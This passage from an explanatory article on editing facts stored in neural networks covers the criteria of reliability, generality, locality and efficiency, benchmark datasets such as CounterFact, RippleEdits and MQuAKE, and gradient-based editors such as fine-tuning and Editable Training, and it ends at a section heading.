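# Reliability, Locality and Efficiency in Editing the Facts a Neural Network Has Learned

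## What it means to edit a fact, and the three requirements

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is the practice of changing a trained neural network's answers to chosen inputs without retraining it. The usual reason is that a fact is out of date. For example, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister on July 20, 2026 (Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026). A language model whose training text ends before that day will normally still name Starmer. The operator wants that answer to change, however the user words the question, and wants the model's other answers to stay the same.

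A language model has no entry for "prime minister" that someone could find and overwrite. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It stores the fact that Keir Starmer is prime minister only as a tendency to give the tokens of his name high probabilities after "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". Researchers write this fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer). An edit request keeps the subject and relation, supplies a new object, and includes a prompt for which the new object is the intended answer.

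Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, explained why two older ways of correcting a network are not good enough. One is to retrain the network on its original data plus the correction, which repeats the whole training run to fix one answer. The other is to keep a lookup table of corrections that overrules the network whenever a listed input arrives. The table takes little compute, but it fails on small changes to the input, such as a new camera angle on the same object or a paraphrase of the same question. For example, an entry for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" does not correct the network's answer to "Who runs Britain now?"

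### The 2020 definition

Sinitsin and colleagues worked on image classifiers and translation systems, not on stored facts, but later work on facts grew out of their definition. They write the network as $f(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. An editor is a function that takes the parameters and a constraint and returns new parameters:

$$\hat\theta = \mathrm{Edit}(\theta, l_e), \qquad \text{with the aim that } l_e(\hat\theta)\le 0.$$

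The constraint $l_e$ expresses the change someone wants. For a classifier that should give input $x$ the label $y_{ref}$, they use

$$l_e(\hat\theta)=\max_{y_i}\log p(y_i\mid x,\hat\theta)-\log p(y_{ref}\mid x,\hat\theta).$$

This is the gap in log probability between the most probable answer and the wanted one. It is never negative, because the wanted answer is one of the candidates, and it is zero exactly when the wanted answer is the most probable. Suppose the wanted answer is Burnham, but the model gives Starmer a probability of 0.60 and Burnham 0.05. The gap is $\log(0.60/0.05)$, or about 2.5. Once Burnham leads, even by 0.41 to 0.40, the gap is zero and the edit counts as done, regardless of the size of the lead.

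An editor of practical use then has to meet three requirements:

- Reliability: it must guarantee that the edited parameters satisfy the constraint, for whatever family of constraints it is meant to handle.
- Locality: it should disturb the network's outputs as little as possible beyond what the constraint demands.
- Efficiency: it should need little running time and memory.

Only reliability is a guarantee here. The other two are matters of degree, and an editor can have more or less of them. For classifiers, Sinitsin and colleagues make locality concrete with a control set $X_c$, a collection of inputs unrelated to the edit, on which the editor should change as few predictions as possible:

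$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_c}\,\#\big[f(x,\hat\theta)\neq f(x,\theta)\big]\to\min.$$

The count compares the edited model's predictions with the old model's, not with the truth. If the old model has the capital of Namibia wrong and an edit about Britain happens to correct it, the count rises by one, just as it would for a new error. There is a decent argument for this seemingly perverse rule. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, point out that the operators of a deployed model may already have analysed and tested its predictions at length, so any unannounced change causes them problems. The count covers only the control set $X_c$, so damage outside that set goes unrecorded.

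Sinitsin and colleagues reject the lookup table because it fails on paraphrases, but none of their three requirements covers paraphrases. The constraint in their example concerns a single input. Judged by the three requirements alone, a lookup table would do very well, because it always returns the listed answer, leaves the outputs for all other inputs unchanged, and needs almost no computation.

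### How the list changed

Later work filled this gap, though researchers took a while to agree on a name for the added requirement. De Cao and colleagues called it "consistency", meaning that an edit should carry over to equivalent wordings. They also used "reliability" and "generality" in senses that did not last. "Reliability" covered both making the change and leaving everything else unchanged, while "generality" meant that the editor works on ordinary models, without the special advance training that Sinitsin and colleagues' method requires.

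The version that lasted came from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), who introduced an editor called MEND in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. They kept reliability, locality and efficiency and added generality in its present sense: the edited model also gives the new answer to inputs in the "equivalence neighbourhood" of the edit prompt, such as its rephrasings. Their running example was changing the British prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. After they edited a small question-answering model with "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", it also answered "Who is the UK PM?" with Johnson. An edit can also change too much. After they made Andrés Manuel López Obrador the president of Mexico in another edit, the model also named him as the vice president.

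Mitchell and colleagues changed the yardstick for locality as well. Instead of counting changed predictions they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Here $p$ is the model's distribution over answers before the edit and $q$ the distribution after it. Say a model puts 0.9 on "Barcelona" for some unrelated football question before an edit and 0.6 after it, with the remainder on one other club. The top answer is the same, so the 2020 count registers no change at all, while the KL divergence is about 0.23. It picks up a weakening that has not yet turned into a wrong answer.

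Their definition of efficiency is also more exact than the original. It covers the time and memory needed to prepare the editor as well as to run it, which matters a good deal for editors that are themselves trained networks.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) later introduced the editor ROME and used different names for the requirements. It reported efficacy, generalization and specificity, which correspond to reliability, generality and locality. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME's successor MEMIT, kept these names and illustrated them with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The edit is effective if "baseball" becomes more probable than "basketball". It generalizes if a reworded question also gets "baseball", and it is specific if Kobe Bryant still plays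 basketball. Both papers also measure fluency, since an edited model may produce text like "baseball baseball baseball". Their headline score averages efficacy, generalization and specificity, but does not include efficiency.

That omission became normal. *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2022) restated the 2020 list but called only reliability and locality essential, and said that efficiency makes an editor usable. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used comparison, defined a good edit by reliability, generalization and locality, and covered time and memory separately. In the same year, *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) observed that efficiency "tends to be disregarded in academic literature" and asked researchers to report all four properties. The request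 is reasonable, because saving time and computation is a main reason to edit a model rather than retrain it. An editor that needs as much of both as retraining has no purpose, even if it passes every other test.

The request seems to have had little effect. Nine papers from April to November 2026 set out criteria for a good edit, and none includes efficiency. Most list the same three criteria, which *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) calls "core criteria", *ALOE* (2026) "standard dimensions", and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) "standard metrics". *ROSE* (2026) uses them for models that also take images. When a paper adds a fourth criterion, as *KLOD* (2026) does, it is the model's general capability.

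Papers on model editing now mostly mention efficiency as a goal but leave it out of their lists of desired properties. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the field's aim as efficient, low-resource modification, then lists efficacy, locality and generalization. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, also name three desirable properties and mention efficiency in the next sentence. They do report computational requirements, including one that the three-item list can hide. MEMIT, or its successor AlphaEdit, needs about 56 hours of preparation on a single GPU before it can make a first edit to an eight-billion-parameter model.

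The names of the requirements also vary, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing scores across papers. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports much the same thing as "reliability" on one dataset and "efficacy" on another. *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for the success of the edit itself, while the ROME paper used it to mean that other facts stayed as they were.

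| Work | New answer appears | Rephrasings follow | Other answers stay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitsin and colleagues | reliability | not listed | locality | efficiency |
| De Cao and colleagues | reliability | consistency | reliability | not listed |
| Mitchell and colleagues | reliability | generality | locality | efficiency |
| Meng and colleagues, on ROME | efficacy | generalization | specificity | not listed |
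| *MuEdit* | specificity | generality | locality | not listed |

From here on the words are reliability, generality, locality and efficiency, in the sense Mitchell and colleagues gave them.

### The weights that fact editors change

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers as a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Every layer adds two things to that vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer, or feed-forward part, works on each token by itself, in three steps: a first weight matrix $W_{in}$ multiplies the vector $h$ (after a rescaling), a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on the result, and a second matrix $W_{out}$ turns that into the layer's output,

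$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}h).$$

Many fact editors change only the second matrix, $W_{out}$. ROME and MEMIT treat it as a lookup, in which the input vector $k=\sigma(W_{in}h)$ is a key that encodes the subject and the output vector $v=W_{out}k$ is a value that encodes what the model has stored about that subject. They edit a fact by altering $W_{out}$ so that the subject's key produces a different value. Mitchell and colleagues found that several quite different editors generally did better on MLP layers than on attention layers, which gives some practical support for editing this part of the network.

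The same picture shows why locality is hard. If the editor adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W_{out}$, the output for every other key $k'$ changes by $\Delta k'$. Every input goes through $W_{out}$, so the edit leaves the output for a key unchanged only if $\Delta k' = 0$.

### One edit, a batch, or a sequence

Sinitsin and colleagues considered single edits, each starting from the same original network, and explicitly said that their problem was not sequential. In practice, a network usually needs many edits, some at the same time and others later. A change of government, for example, can replace a whole cabinet in a day, and other facts will change the following month.

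Batch editing puts many requests into the model in one update. The requests must not contradict each other, so in the MEMIT paper Meng and colleagues exclude any pair with the same subject and relation but different objects. Sequential editing applies requests one after another, each to the model that the last edit produced. Mazzia and colleagues write this as $f_t = KE(f_{t-1}, \mathcal{B}_t)$, where $KE$ is the editor and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of one or more requests that arrive at step $t$. A sequential editor has to preserve its earlier edits as well as everything the model learned in training.

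The default procedure behind published scores, as Yao and colleagues described it in 2023, is to edit one fact, test the model, undo the edit and go on to the next. A success rate of 99% over a thousand such trials doesn't show how reliable a model would be after a thousand edits, because each trial tests a model with only one.

### The two standard datasets

Tests of fact editing often use two datasets. The older, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), is a question-answering set from 2017 that De Cao and colleagues were the first to use for editing. One record concerns the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank. The edit prompt is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer to install is 1958. A rephrasing, "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", tests generality. These rephrasings are typically clumsy because a program made them by translating questions into another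 language and back. One unrelated question, about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended (16 August 1975), tests locality.

The answers in the ROME and MEMIT versions of zsRE are true, so the dataset resembles the prime-minister case, but a model may already give these answers and need no edit. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 22.2% on the answers that Meng and colleagues meant to install. Mitchell and colleagues avoided this problem by installing plausible alternatives generated by another model, so results on "zsRE" do not always come from the same task. The locality questions are also a weak test, because a randomly chosen question is usually so unrelated to the edit that even an imprecise method leaves the answer unchanged. The unedited model scored 24.2% on them, and after editing with seven different methods, the scores all lay between 23.2% and 24.9%.

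Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder on both counts. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a false answer that the model initially rates as improbable, so a successful edit is unlikely to reflect knowledge the model already had. Record 1067 moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and two paraphrases test generality, one of them "Gazi University is headquartered in". Ten neighbourhood prompts test locality with other subjects for which Ankara should remain the answer, including the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and the broadcaster TRT Haber. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because the model represents them much as it represents the edited subject, so the edit is most likely to affect them too. Each record also has openings for free text, such as "One can get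 to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", which a model that has absorbed the edit should continue by writing about Glasgow, even without a direct question.

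## Deciding which answers should change

An edit request settles the answer to a single prompt. To test reliability beyond that prompt, or to test locality at all, someone first has to draw the edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change because of the edit. Meng and colleagues illustrate ROME with an edit that moves the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, to Paris. Questions to the edited model fall into five groups:

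| Question | Old answer | Wanted answer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in the city of | Seattle | Paris | exact prompt |
| Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle? | Seattle | Paris | rephrasing |
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France | consequence that must change |
| When did the Space Needle open? | 1962 | 1962 | same subject, must stay |
| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle | Seattle | unrelated to the edit |

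For some questions, it is harder to tell whether the answer should change. The tower was built for the 1962 world's fair in Seattle. The request could mean either that someone later moved it to Paris or that it has always stood there. If it was moved, it still opened in 1962 for Seattle's fair. If it has always stood in Paris, that history makes no sense, and even the opening year is in doubt.

The usual definition doesn't cover even the country question. Yao and colleagues allow for two cases. The edited model should give the requested answer if an input is in scope and its old answer if it is out of scope. Here the requested answer is "Paris", but the right answer about the country is "France", which is neither the requested answer nor the old one. Consequences of an edit need a third case, in which someone has to supply a separate new answer for each question.

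### One change, two verdicts

A tester who takes Sinitsin and colleagues' definition of locality literally could put the country question in the control set and count "France" as damage. By contrast, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts that a model has to add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. By this standard, a model that still answers "United States" has failed.

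Their example conflicts with CounterFact. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, they expect the Colosseum to move to France too. In CounterFact, the model should keep the old object for every neighbouring subject that shares it. The Colosseum is in Italy, so it could be one of Rome's neighbours under that rule, and the answer "France" would then fail CounterFact's test but pass theirs.

Researchers disagree on what "ripple effect" means. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the term mainly for unwanted side effects, which an editor should reduce, while Cohen and colleagues use it for changes that a good editor should produce more of.

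### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues turned their view into a dataset, RippleEdits, with six kinds of test:

- Logical generalization: facts that follow by a rule must change. If Prince gains a sibling, that person's siblings must include Prince.
- Compositionality I: the model must combine the edit with facts about the new object, such as the new sibling's profession.
- Compositionality II: the model must combine it with facts that lead to the subject, such as the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
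- Subject aliasing: the edit must hold for "Prince Roger Nelson" too.
- Preservation: when a relation allows several objects, a new one must not displace the others. Prince's sister Tyka Nelson is still his sister.
- Relation specificity: facts about the subject that do not depend on the edited relation must stay.

The dataset's 4,000 edits consist of 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 2,000 false facts, half of them about popular subjects. For each of 54 relations, the researchers decided by hand which other relations depend on it and wrote rules for the new answers. A program then generated roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit, all within two steps of the edited fact.

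These hand-written rules set the edit scope, and they are open to argument. Cohen and colleagues illustrate relation specificity by saying that a new sibling should not change who Prince's mother is. Yet one rule they describe assigns a person their sibling's mother, so Prince's mother would have to change. Both are defensible, since the new sibling might be a full or a half sibling. Their manual check of 200 questions, which found all of them "sound", doesn't settle such cases. The check covered only whether a question made sense (a city can't be someone's sibling), not whether the answer follows from the edit.

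They tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models with up to 20 billion parameters, counting only successful edits and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalization was much harder and depended heavily on the subject. ROME on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so an edit has more consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls logical generalization the hardest category and designs its method to improve it.

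When ROME failed, the model usually avoided answering or gave a new wrong answer. In samples of 200 failures per model, the original answer remained in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact in front of the question, without changing any weights, beat ROME by 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. So when the new fact was in the prompt, that model could work out many consequences that it missed when ROME had written the fact into its weights.

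### MQuAKE and questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on answers that a model reaches through a chain of facts. Changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, for example, should change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The dataset has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. The invented edits can be odd. In one case, the first edit makes James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow, the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the second moves the university to Beijing. The answer to where the creator's employer has its headquarters should then change from Emeryville, California, to Beijing.

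Each case has a chain of two to four facts and three wordings of the question, and one correct answer out of three is enough. Zhong and colleagues also removed chains containing facts that GPT-J could not recall, so ignorance of the other links is no excuse. Results on a subset of 3,000 invented cases were very poor:

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Answered with written steps |
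|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT, the model could usually state every fact in the chain separately, but it rarely combined them. Writing out the steps helped, most of all after ROME, but accuracy was still about half its earlier level. On the real changes, ROME and MEMIT each installed 100% of the edits, but after either one the model answered only 0.3% of the chain questions correctly. It did much better after MEND, answering 38.2% correctly when it wrote out its steps, compared with 46.8% before editing.

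Zhong and colleagues' remedy, MeLLo, stores the edits in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has the model split the question into smaller ones and check each provisional answer against the most relevant stored edit. This raised GPT-J's score to 38.9% on the invented cases.

When many edits go into one model together, an edit from one case may also change the right answer in another. Zhong and colleagues had to correct their 3,000-case subset in September 2024 because of such conflicts. To distinguish possible causes of failure on two-step questions, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full question separately. It also treats edits to the first step and to the second as different tests.

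### Edits that work in one direction

Some consequences of an edit require no chain of inference because they state the same fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations in the model, so changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME stores a fact under a key for its subject, and a prompt about Seattle produces a different key from a prompt about the Space Needle.

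Yao and colleagues measured this as part of portability, their term for how well an edit transfers to related content. On GPT-J, ROME scored 37.4% when the subject was given another name, 46.4% on the reversed relation, and 50.9% on questions that needed one more step of reasoning. MEND scored 42.5%, 0.0% and 11.3% on the same tests.

The low score for other names is surprising given the scores of 86.8% or more on RippleEdits. This is probably partly because Cohen and colleagues dropped questions the model could not answer before the edit, which removed aliases it never knew. The lower score is more relevant to an operator whose users type those aliases.

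For the reversed question, the operator also has to choose the new answer. Moving the Space Needle to Paris removes it from Seattle but doesn't determine which landmark takes its place.

### Linked facts in 2026

More recent editors also have these problems. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* sorts the facts around each edit into those that should change and those that should stay. The researchers gave five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, only the edit and then tested GPT-J on the surrounding facts. On average, only 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed lost their correct answers.

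One of their cases changes the team of the basketball player LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. After an edit with MEMIT, the model correctly named the Lakers and their arena in Los Angeles, but gave Cleveland as the team's city. It also named the Lakers as the team that drafted James. The Cavaliers drafted him, and the edit should not have changed that answer.

The edit can also include the linked facts, but this works only up to a point. When the researchers varied the number of linked facts, counting both those to change and those to keep, the reliability of MEMIT and AlphaEdit fell markedly beyond eight, and moving Rome to France would affect far more than that.

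Their own method, JNO, plans all the changes together before it touches the weights. For the edit and each consequence $i$, it looks for a new value $v_i$ to store under the key $k_i$, by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first term makes each new object $o_i^*$ probable. The second keeps the new value close to the old one, $Wk_i$, and is stricter when $d_i$ is large, which means that the key resembles that of a fact to be kept. The third discourages very different values for facts with similar keys (large $s_{ij}$), because one weight matrix would have difficulty separating them. If the planned values still do not produce the intended answers, JNO rejects the edit.

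On Llama 3 8B, JNO's reliability held nearly steady up to 20 linked facts. JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization in RippleEdits, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit, but its reliability was lower, at 96.2% compared with 99.2%. Both methods still struggled with chains of facts. On 200 MQuAKE cases, AlphaEdit averaged 31.7% and JNO 37.2%, even though the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one.

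All this depends on the lists of linked facts being right. An audit of 200 RippleEdits requests, with up to six linked facts for each, found that 92.5% of the lists were free of errors and conflicts. In the remaining 7.5%, an editor that followed the list exactly would have made a wrong change or protected a fact it should have changed.

### The same edit, local or not

*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a locality result depends on which facts the tester chooses to protect. The study covers knowledge-graph embeddings, not language models. Such a system stores a vector for each entity, scores every candidate answer to a query such as "Marie Curie, occupation", and returns a ranked list. An edit might change the vector for "chemist" so that "chemist" enters the top ten for that query. Lai and colleagues counted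 damage whenever a correct answer fell out of a query's top ten.

They applied this count to 300 corrections in each of two embedding models, DistMult and ComplEx, with three choices of protected facts:

| Protected facts | Example | Damaging edits, DistMult | Damaging edits, ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that use the edited vector | Linus Pauling is a chemist | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Other correct answers to the same query | Marie Curie is a physicist | 243 of 300 | 238 of 300 |
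| Correct answers to any query with the same relation | Albert Einstein is a physicist | 262 of 300 | 259 of 300 |

These figures are for the simplest editor, which moves the wanted answer's vector just far enough to reach the top ten. "Chemist" also rises in other people's lists, so Pauling keeps it, but it can push "physicist" out. A different editor, which lowers the competitors by changing the vector for Curie, reversed the pattern, so neither editor is consistently more local. On DistMult, the second editor did damage in 25, 14 and 11 cases respectively.

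The counts do not apply to language models, which have no top-ten list of this kind. Lai and colleagues' advice to choose the protected facts before evaluating an editor still applies. A developer who chooses them afterwards can pick whichever set makes the editor look harmless.

### Is there a correct scope?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubt that an edit request alone determines a single correct scope. Researchers often say that an edited model should remain logically consistent. This requirement makes editing a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have no single accepted theory of belief revision.

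The main difficulty is that new information usually fits several possible worlds. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but often nobody can say which that is. A Bayesian, who treats beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence, can give an answer, but it depends on what the agent believed before, so two rational agents may draw different conclusions from the same fact. Editing datasets add to the difficulty by leaving out context. They include statements such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source and no explanation of how the tower got there.

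A natural reply is that users can specify the scope. An operator doesn't need a theory of rational belief to write down that the country should change and the opening year should not. Hase and colleagues' own experiment is a good test of this reply, because they specified everything. They built an artificial world of 100,000 facts, decided by hand which properties depend on which, and trained a small language model on sentences about it. In that world, a person's education affects their likely occupation, and a Bayesian model gives the exact probability of each occupation $o_d$ for a person $s$:

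$$p(o_d\mid s)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s),$$

where $o_u$ runs over the places where the person may have studied. If an edit makes one university 95% certain, and 60% of its graduates are politicians, then "politician" must get a probability of at least 0.57.

Once the scope is fixed, correct answers exist and anyone can score an edit against them. The reply therefore meets the objection that there is nothing to test, but the edits can still fail. Hase and colleagues edited the model with a light form of fine-tuning that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. When an edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, the model gave the requested answer 100% of the time and the correct second fact 1% of the time. Answers about other people barely changed. An evaluation limited to the edit prompt and unrelated subjects would have rated these edits almost perfect.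 The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues allow that a larger one might do better.

The scope of an edit is also much easier to specify when the new fact is true. After a change of prime minister, for example, an operator can look up whom the new prime minister is married to. The list of affected facts may still be long, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine it automatically. Hase and colleagues note that nearly all evaluations instead replace true answers with false ones, which is where the problem of possible worlds is worst. For an invented edit such as the Space Needle's move to Paris, the operator has to choose the consequences. Some questions, such as which world's fair the tower was built for, are better left out of the score unless the request includes an explanation of how the tower came to be in Paris.

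## Editing with gradients, from fine-tuning to MEND

The obvious way to change an answer is to train the model a little more. Fine-tuning on an edit request uses the same procedure that trained the model in the first place, but with a single example. A loss measures how far the model is from the requested answer, usually as $L=-\log p(y_e\mid x_e,\theta)$, where $x_e$ is the edit prompt and $y_e$ the new answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each parameter, and the editor moves every parameter a small step the other way:

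$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L .$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Sinitsin and colleagues use this step as their simplest editor, with their constraint $l_e$ as the loss. The editor repeats the step until the desired answer is the most probable or it reaches a fixed limit, such as ten steps. On a small image classifier, it needed between three and four steps on average.

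### Why one example is not enough

The loss is computed on one prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the model also gives the new answer to a paraphrase or changes its answer to an unrelated question. The gradient step's effect on those other inputs depends on how it alters the weights, and for a single weight matrix this effect is easy to work out.

Suppose a matrix $W$ multiplies an input vector $u$ to give $z=Wu$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only $z_i$, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. Therefore

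$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i u_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L=\delta u^\top .$$

This is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of one vector times every entry of the other. For example, if $\delta=(2,-1)$ and $u=(3,0,1)$, the gradient has the rows $(6,0,2)$ and $(-3,0,-1)$.

A step of fine-tuning adds $-\alpha\,\delta u^\top$ to $W$. For some other input $u'$, the output of the matrix then shifts by

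$$-\alpha\,(u\cdot u')\,\delta .$$

The shift always lies along the same line, and its size depends on how much $u'$ overlaps with $u$. A rephrasing of the edit prompt usually produces a vector similar to $u$, so much of the edit applies to it. Just as much applies to an unrelated question that happens to produce a similar vector. If a paraphrase produces a rather different vector, the edit may not affect it at all.

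De Cao and colleagues observed both failures when they fine-tuned small models on one edit at a time. When they updated all layers of a question-answering model, it gave the new answer every time but kept only 67.55% of its other predictions. When they updated only the first layer of a fact-checking model, it kept 99.44% of its other predictions but applied the edit to only 42.24% of paraphrases.

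The damage is far worse when fine-tuning lasts longer. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) changed 32 facts in BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Before the changes, the model answered 50.50% of all factual prompts correctly. After they fine-tuned a single layer on the 32 changes, it answered at least 77.5% of the prompts about those facts correctly, but its accuracy on the other prompts was only 0.37%, 15.09% or 1.12%, depending on the layer.

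Their remedy was to limit how far any weight may move from its original value:

$$\min_\theta \frac1m\sum_{x\in D_M}L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $D_M$ holds the $m$ prompts for the changed facts and the norm is the largest change to any single weight. With a well-chosen limit on the last layer, accuracy was 77.84% on the changed facts and 43.40% on the others, which is a huge improvement for such a simple rule. The limit is only a stand-in for locality, though. As De Cao and colleagues object, a small change in the weights can alter many outputs, because the network is highly nonlinear. On their question-answering task, the constrained method preserved more predictions than ordinary fine-tuning but made only about 81% of the edits.

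### Editable Training

Sinitsin and colleagues kept the gradient-descent editor and changed the network it works on. Their method, Editable Training, prepares the parameters in advance so that a few gradient steps will later make an edit without much damage. It borrows from meta-learning, in which training improves a learning procedure instead of just the answers to one task. Each round has four steps:

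1. Draw a training image $x$ and a random label for it, which will usually be wrong.
2. Run the editor for up to $k$ steps, as if an operator had requested that label. This gives edited parameters $\hat\theta$.
3. Compute a loss with three terms, using both the original parameters and the edited ones:

$$\mathcal L_{base}(\theta)+c_{edit}\max\big(0,\,l_e(\hat\theta)\big)+c_{loc}\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)\big).$$

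4. Find the gradient of this loss with respect to the original parameters $\theta$, by tracing it back through all the editing steps, and update $\theta$.

The first term is the loss on the ordinary task, such as classifying images. The second is zero if the edit succeeded within $k$ steps, so it rewards reliability and speed. The third penalises changes in the network's predictions on other images. The weights $c_{edit}$ and $c_{loc}$ set the balance between the terms. Training also adjusts the editor's learning rate.

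Sinitsin and colleagues ran their main test on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They made 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random label to one test image, and measured drawdown, the average change in error on the whole test set caused by an edit. Plain gradient descent on the ordinary network had a drawdown of 3.8%, or 380 of the 10,000 test images, and 98.8% of its edits succeeded. RMSProp, a variant that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, reduced drawdown to 1.77% when it edited only one block of layers. Editable Training with RMSProp on the same block reduced it to 0.86%. All the edits succeeded in both RMSProp tests. Editable Training barely changed the network's error before any edit, which was 6.31% compared with 6.3% for the ordinary network.

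A better update rule and a better choice of layers therefore produced more than half of the improvement from 3.8% to 0.86%, without any special training. A poor choice of rule can also make drawdown much worse. With Adam, a very common optimiser that adds momentum to such steps, it was 19.4%.

Training from scratch for the sake of later edits is rarely practical, so the next experiment started from networks that others had already trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. Here the base term kept the new network's predictions close to the old one's. Sinitsin and colleagues edited either an existing block of layers or an extra layer that they had added near the end. Their edits again used random labels:

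| Preparation | Part edited | Drawdown, ResNet-18 | Drawdown, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | existing block | 3.89% | 5.20% |
| None | extra layer | 9.18% | 9.05% |
| Imitating the old network only | extra layer | 2.80% | 1.67% |
| Editable Training | existing block | 3.78% | 4.47% |
| Editable Training | extra layer | 0.57% | 0.96% |

The fall in drawdown from 9.18% to 0.57% on ResNet-18 exaggerates the effect of Editable Training, because the extra layer in the unprepared network had random weights, which made it a poor place to edit. Training that layer merely to imitate the old network reduced drawdown to 2.80%, so the fairer comparison is between 2.80% and 0.57%, which is still a large gain. The method achieved very little when the edits were made to the existing block.

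In a more realistic test than random labels, Sinitsin and colleagues corrected the network's answers for 1,000 photographs that are especially hard for neural networks to classify. Drawdown was 4.54% without preparation, 1.62% after imitation alone and 0.314% after Editable Training. It fell to 0.146% when the labels used in training resembled the corrections an operator would probably make. The method also more than halved the loss of translation quality per edit in a translation model.

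Editable Training has two drawbacks for large language models. It alters the model before anyone has requested an edit, so the operator has to test the model again. It also uses a lot of memory, because step 4 differentiates through earlier gradient steps and because the third term compares two sets of parameters.

### KnowledgeEditor

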